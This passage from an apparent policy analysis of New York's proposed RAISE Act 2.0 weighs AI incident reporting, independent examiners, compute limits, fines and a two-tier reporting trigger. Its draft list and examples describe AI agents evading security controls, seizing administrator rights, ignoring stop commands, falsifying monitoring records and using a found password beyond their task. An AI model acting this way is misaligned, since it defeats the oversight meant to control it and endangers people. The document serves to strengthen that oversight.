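The proposal would apply to companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on developing them over three years, according to StateScoop. This would include a company that has raised a lot of money but hasn't released a product. If such a company spent $1.5 billion on training and earned nothing, it would count as a small developer under the present Act and wouldn't have to write a framework or face fines. However, a spending test alone would miss a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent only $400 million on its models, so the safest draft would cover a developer that meets either the spending test or the revenue test. It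 would also have to specify whether salaries, failed training runs and computing bought from an affiliate count as spending.

The bill has its own 72-hour deadline for reporting a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate AI research. Automated research means using AI models to develop the next models, and the worry is that development will then outpace safety work. The new duty would fill a real gap by covering what a developer learns about a model, so an alarming test result could require a report even if the model had done nothing wrong outside the test. But Governor Hochul objected to the 2025 bill for lacking specificity, and she could easily object to "significant" increases in risk for the same reason. A fixed list of reportable test results, agreed in advance with each developer, would answer much of that objection.

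Companies would also report every quarter on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research is automated. The extent of automation is hard to measure. A laboratory whose models write nearly all its code, but whose staff choose every experiment, could honestly give a high figure or a low one. DIGIT would need to prescribe a method of measurement before it could compare two companies.

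The bill's requirement for independent examiners would probably do the most for incident reporting. The state would license them to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. BK Reader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* (2026) adds that the bill would require risk assessments every 90 days. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the experts need the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them". He pointed out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access and only a few days. An examiner with a legal right of access might find a falsified log that nobody had reported, as DFS found one lender's hidden breach during a routine examination.

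Few people have the right skills, though, and many of them work for, or hope to work for, the companies they would examine. Gounardes had already proposed outside checks in a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 15 May. The bill would rule out a developer's affiliates as verifiers, which excludes the most obvious conflict of interest. A redraft could also bar examiners from taking a job with a developer for a year or two after examining it.

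The most controversial power would let DIGIT limit the computing a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, for example by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This would restore a power the legislature removed in March. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the 2025 bill for giving the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk" and leaving legislators little say. That criticism applies more strongly to an office that could slow a company's main research project. A developer that trains its models in Texas would surely ask a court whether New York may limit what it does there.

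Limits on computing could also discourage reporting. A developer deciding whether to tell DIGIT about a worrying test result would know that DIGIT might respond by delaying the developer's next model, which could cost far more than any fine. This risk doesn't rule out giving the state the power, but drafters could reduce the risk by requiring an examiner's finding before DIGIT imposes a limit, so that a company's own report would not be enough.

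As of early November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January to pursue it. A separate Gounardes bill, also on the New York State Senate's website, would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by 1 July 2028. Those standards would also help with finding incidents, because developers can currently promise very little about how they will look for them.

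Congress could make these proposals moot by overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would do this, while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to set binding standards and require independent audits, but leave states free to go further. They argued that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

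### Who else should report

Even under a wider duty, developers would not report incidents that they failed to notice or decided to hide. Dixon and Frase, in their 2024 paper on hybrid reporting, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports so that each kind would cover some of the incidents missing from the others. A warehouse manager or an engineer at a laboratory may know of an incident that the developer missed or hid, but neither has a legal duty to tell DIGIT.

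New York already has mandatory reporting, and its portal will take reports from the public, but it lacks a voluntary channel that people would trust with their own mistakes. DIGIT is poorly placed to run one because it can pass reports to the attorney general. The research centre that Governor Hochul launched at Binghamton in November might be a better host because it has no power to punish anyone. It could remove names, look for patterns and send general warnings to every laboratory, roughly as NASA does for pilots. But the centre is also meant to help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, so the legislature would have to forbid it from sharing the identity of anyone who reported.

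Voluntary and public reports would include duplicates, rumours and minor complaints, such as a chatbot being rude. They would also be a poor basis for statistics, because a company whose employees report often would look more dangerous than a secretive one. This matters less if the centre uses the reports as leads.

Two bills in Congress would create federal boards to investigate AI incidents. Senator Ed Markey's bill, proposed in September, would have a board investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill followed in November, after a series of technology outages, and its board would review both cyber and AI incidents. It came with proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology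 companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

A board of this kind would complement New York's reporting duty, because DIGIT could refer an incident to the board and get back an explanation of the cause. The board's value would depend largely on whether it could compel companies to hand over evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate, which an AI company facing a lawsuit might well refuse to do.

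### Protecting the report or protecting the company

According to Hoefer, the more precisely a company explains what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew, the more its report helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The company's lawyers will therefore tend to remove the most informative sentences.

New York could respond with weaker or stronger protections. The weakest would provide that a report isn't an admission of fault, as the rules for medical device makers do. The public would lose almost nothing, and the legislature should probably add this protection whatever else it decides. A stronger rule would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying facts available. The strongest would be a safe harbour from fines for mistakes that a report reveals.

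A safe harbour could shield negligence. Suppose a developer reports in March that its warehouse agent ignores stop commands when its network connection is slow, but does nothing about it, and the agent breaks a worker's arm in June. If the March report protected the company from every consequence, developers could report faults instead of fixing them.

Keeping only the document out of court avoids most of this. The worker's lawyer couldn't show the jury the March report, but could still obtain the agent's logs, question the engineers and prove that the company knew. Proving it this way would take longer and cost more, and some injured people would give up, so the rule fits near misses much better than injuries, where there is already a victim with a claim.

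Relief from fines should also have conditions. It could exclude deliberate violations and false reports, and it could end if the same cause produces a second event after the developer has had a reasonable time to fix it, say 90 days. In the warehouse case, the company would have until June to make the repair, and would lose its protection if it failed to do so and a second event followed.

Most of the evidence on non-punitive reporting concerns pilots and air traffic controllers, so it is uncertain whether companies would write more frankly in return. The state could limit the risk by ending the protection after three years unless legislators renewed it.

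### What silence should cost

BK Reader reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The table compares this with other ways of setting a fine, using the example of a company that hides a first incident for 60 days. It assumes that the company receives the maximum fine and that each company listed has spent enough on its models for the new bill to cover it.

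| Fine | Company with $600 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue | Company with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cap, $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | None, because it isn't a large developer |
| Cap ten times as high | $10 million | $10 million | None, for the same reason |
| 1% of annual revenue | $6 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 million a day | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |

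Raising the cap is the easiest change to draft but would probably have the least effect, since even $10 million is trivial for the biggest companies. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company, but a laboratory funded by investors and earning no revenue would owe nothing. The new spending test is meant to cover such laboratories. The cap could instead be a percentage of revenue or of annual spending on AI, whichever is higher. At 1%, a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI and earned nothing would owe up to $20 million.

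A daily fine grows for as long as the company stays silent. In the earlier example, reporting was cheaper than hiding only if the fine exceeded $500 million, and a fine of $1 million a day would take 500 days to reach that level. At that rate, the smaller company in the table would owe a tenth of its annual revenue for a two-month delay, so a court would need discretion to reduce the fine.

A less obvious defect of daily fines is that they can discourage a company from reporting an incident it has already hidden, because the fine for coming forward grows every day. Suppose a new chief executive learns that her company has hidden an incident for 100 days. If she reports it, the company could owe $100 million. If she says nothing, and there is a 10% chance that the state discovers the incident on day 200, the expected fine is $20 million.

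A discount for late but voluntary reports would change her calculation. With a 90% discount, reporting would cost at most $10 million, half the average cost of staying silent. To keep companies from hiding incidents until a journalist calls, the discount should apply only if the company reports before it has reason to think that anyone outside knows. It should also shrink over time, perhaps to 50% after three months. Lawyers would argue about what the company had reason to think, but the discount seems worthwhile despite those disputes.

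None of these fines would matter to a small frontier developer unless the legislature also extended section 1427 to it.

### A two-tier trigger

The following draft puts serious events and near misses in separate tiers.

A developer must tell DIGIT within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one of these events has happened. The duty covers frontier models and models in training that the developer intends to become frontier models.

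1. Someone copied the model's unpublished weights without permission, altered them, or gained access to them from outside the company.
2. The model got past a security control on somebody else's computers when neither its developer nor its user had told it to.
3. The model gained administrator rights that nobody gave it, or kept working after a command to stop until someone cut off its access.
4. The model switched off or falsified records that its developer uses to monitor it, except in a test designed to see whether it would.
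5. The developer told another government body about a safety failure involving the model.
6. Anything else happened that the Act already counts as a critical safety incident.

**Quarterly list.** Every three months, the developer must send DIGIT a list of near misses, meaning events in which at least one safeguard failed and only another safeguard, or luck, prevented something in items 1 to 4. For each kind of event, the list must give the number of cases, what stopped them and what the developer has changed. Nobody may use the list as evidence against the developer in court, and the state may not fine the developer for a mistake the state first learned of from the list. Injured people may still sue and use the logs and witnesses. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, false entries or a cause the developer reported but left unrepaired for 90 days.

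Suppose a contractor copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a portable drive on a Tuesday. The company's security staff find out at noon on Thursday and recover the drive on Friday, and the contractor says he only wanted to run the model at home. The present Act requires nothing of the company because nobody has been hurt. Under the draft, the company would have to notify DIGIT by noon on Sunday. The company couldn't prove that he hadn't made a second copy, even if it felt that the danger had passed. If one turned up later, DIGIT would know whose model to suspect.

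In the second, less clear-cut event, a laboratory asks an agent to speed up some scheduling software. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file and tries to log in, but fails because the system also requires a code from the administrator's phone. This belongs on the quarterly list, because one safeguard (keeping passwords private) failed and another worked. If the agent had got in, even for four minutes, the company would have had 72 hours to report it. An engineer could use the login records to tell the two cases apart, without deciding whether the agent had meant to deceive anyone.

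The draft could miss harm done by an agent that already had broad rights. If staff had given the agent in this example administrator rights at the start, it could have deleted a year of research data against its instructions without triggering any of items 1 to 4. Worse, a developer could avoid reports by giving all its agents broad rights from the start, so that they never gained new ones. Examiners or minimum standards for frameworks would have to deal with that.

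The workload looks manageable for DIGIT. If six developers each sent two prompt notices a month and DIGIT spent 10 hours on each, the notices would take 1,440 hours a year. The developers' 24 quarterly lists, at 40 hours each, would add 960 hours. The total of 2,400 hours would require between one and two full-time staff. If every developer sent 80 notices a year, the number of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, DIGIT would need about three full-time staff. Developers would pay for those staff through their share of DIGIT's costs, and would spend much more of their own engineers' time searching logs for near misses.

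The draft would also end New York's alignment with California and Illinois, so companies would have to learn a second test. Legislators or DIGIT would have to revise the list as agents misbehaved in new ways. The protection would sometimes be galling. For example, DIGIT might read that a company had left an administrator's password in a shared file for a year, and the attorney general could not fine the company.
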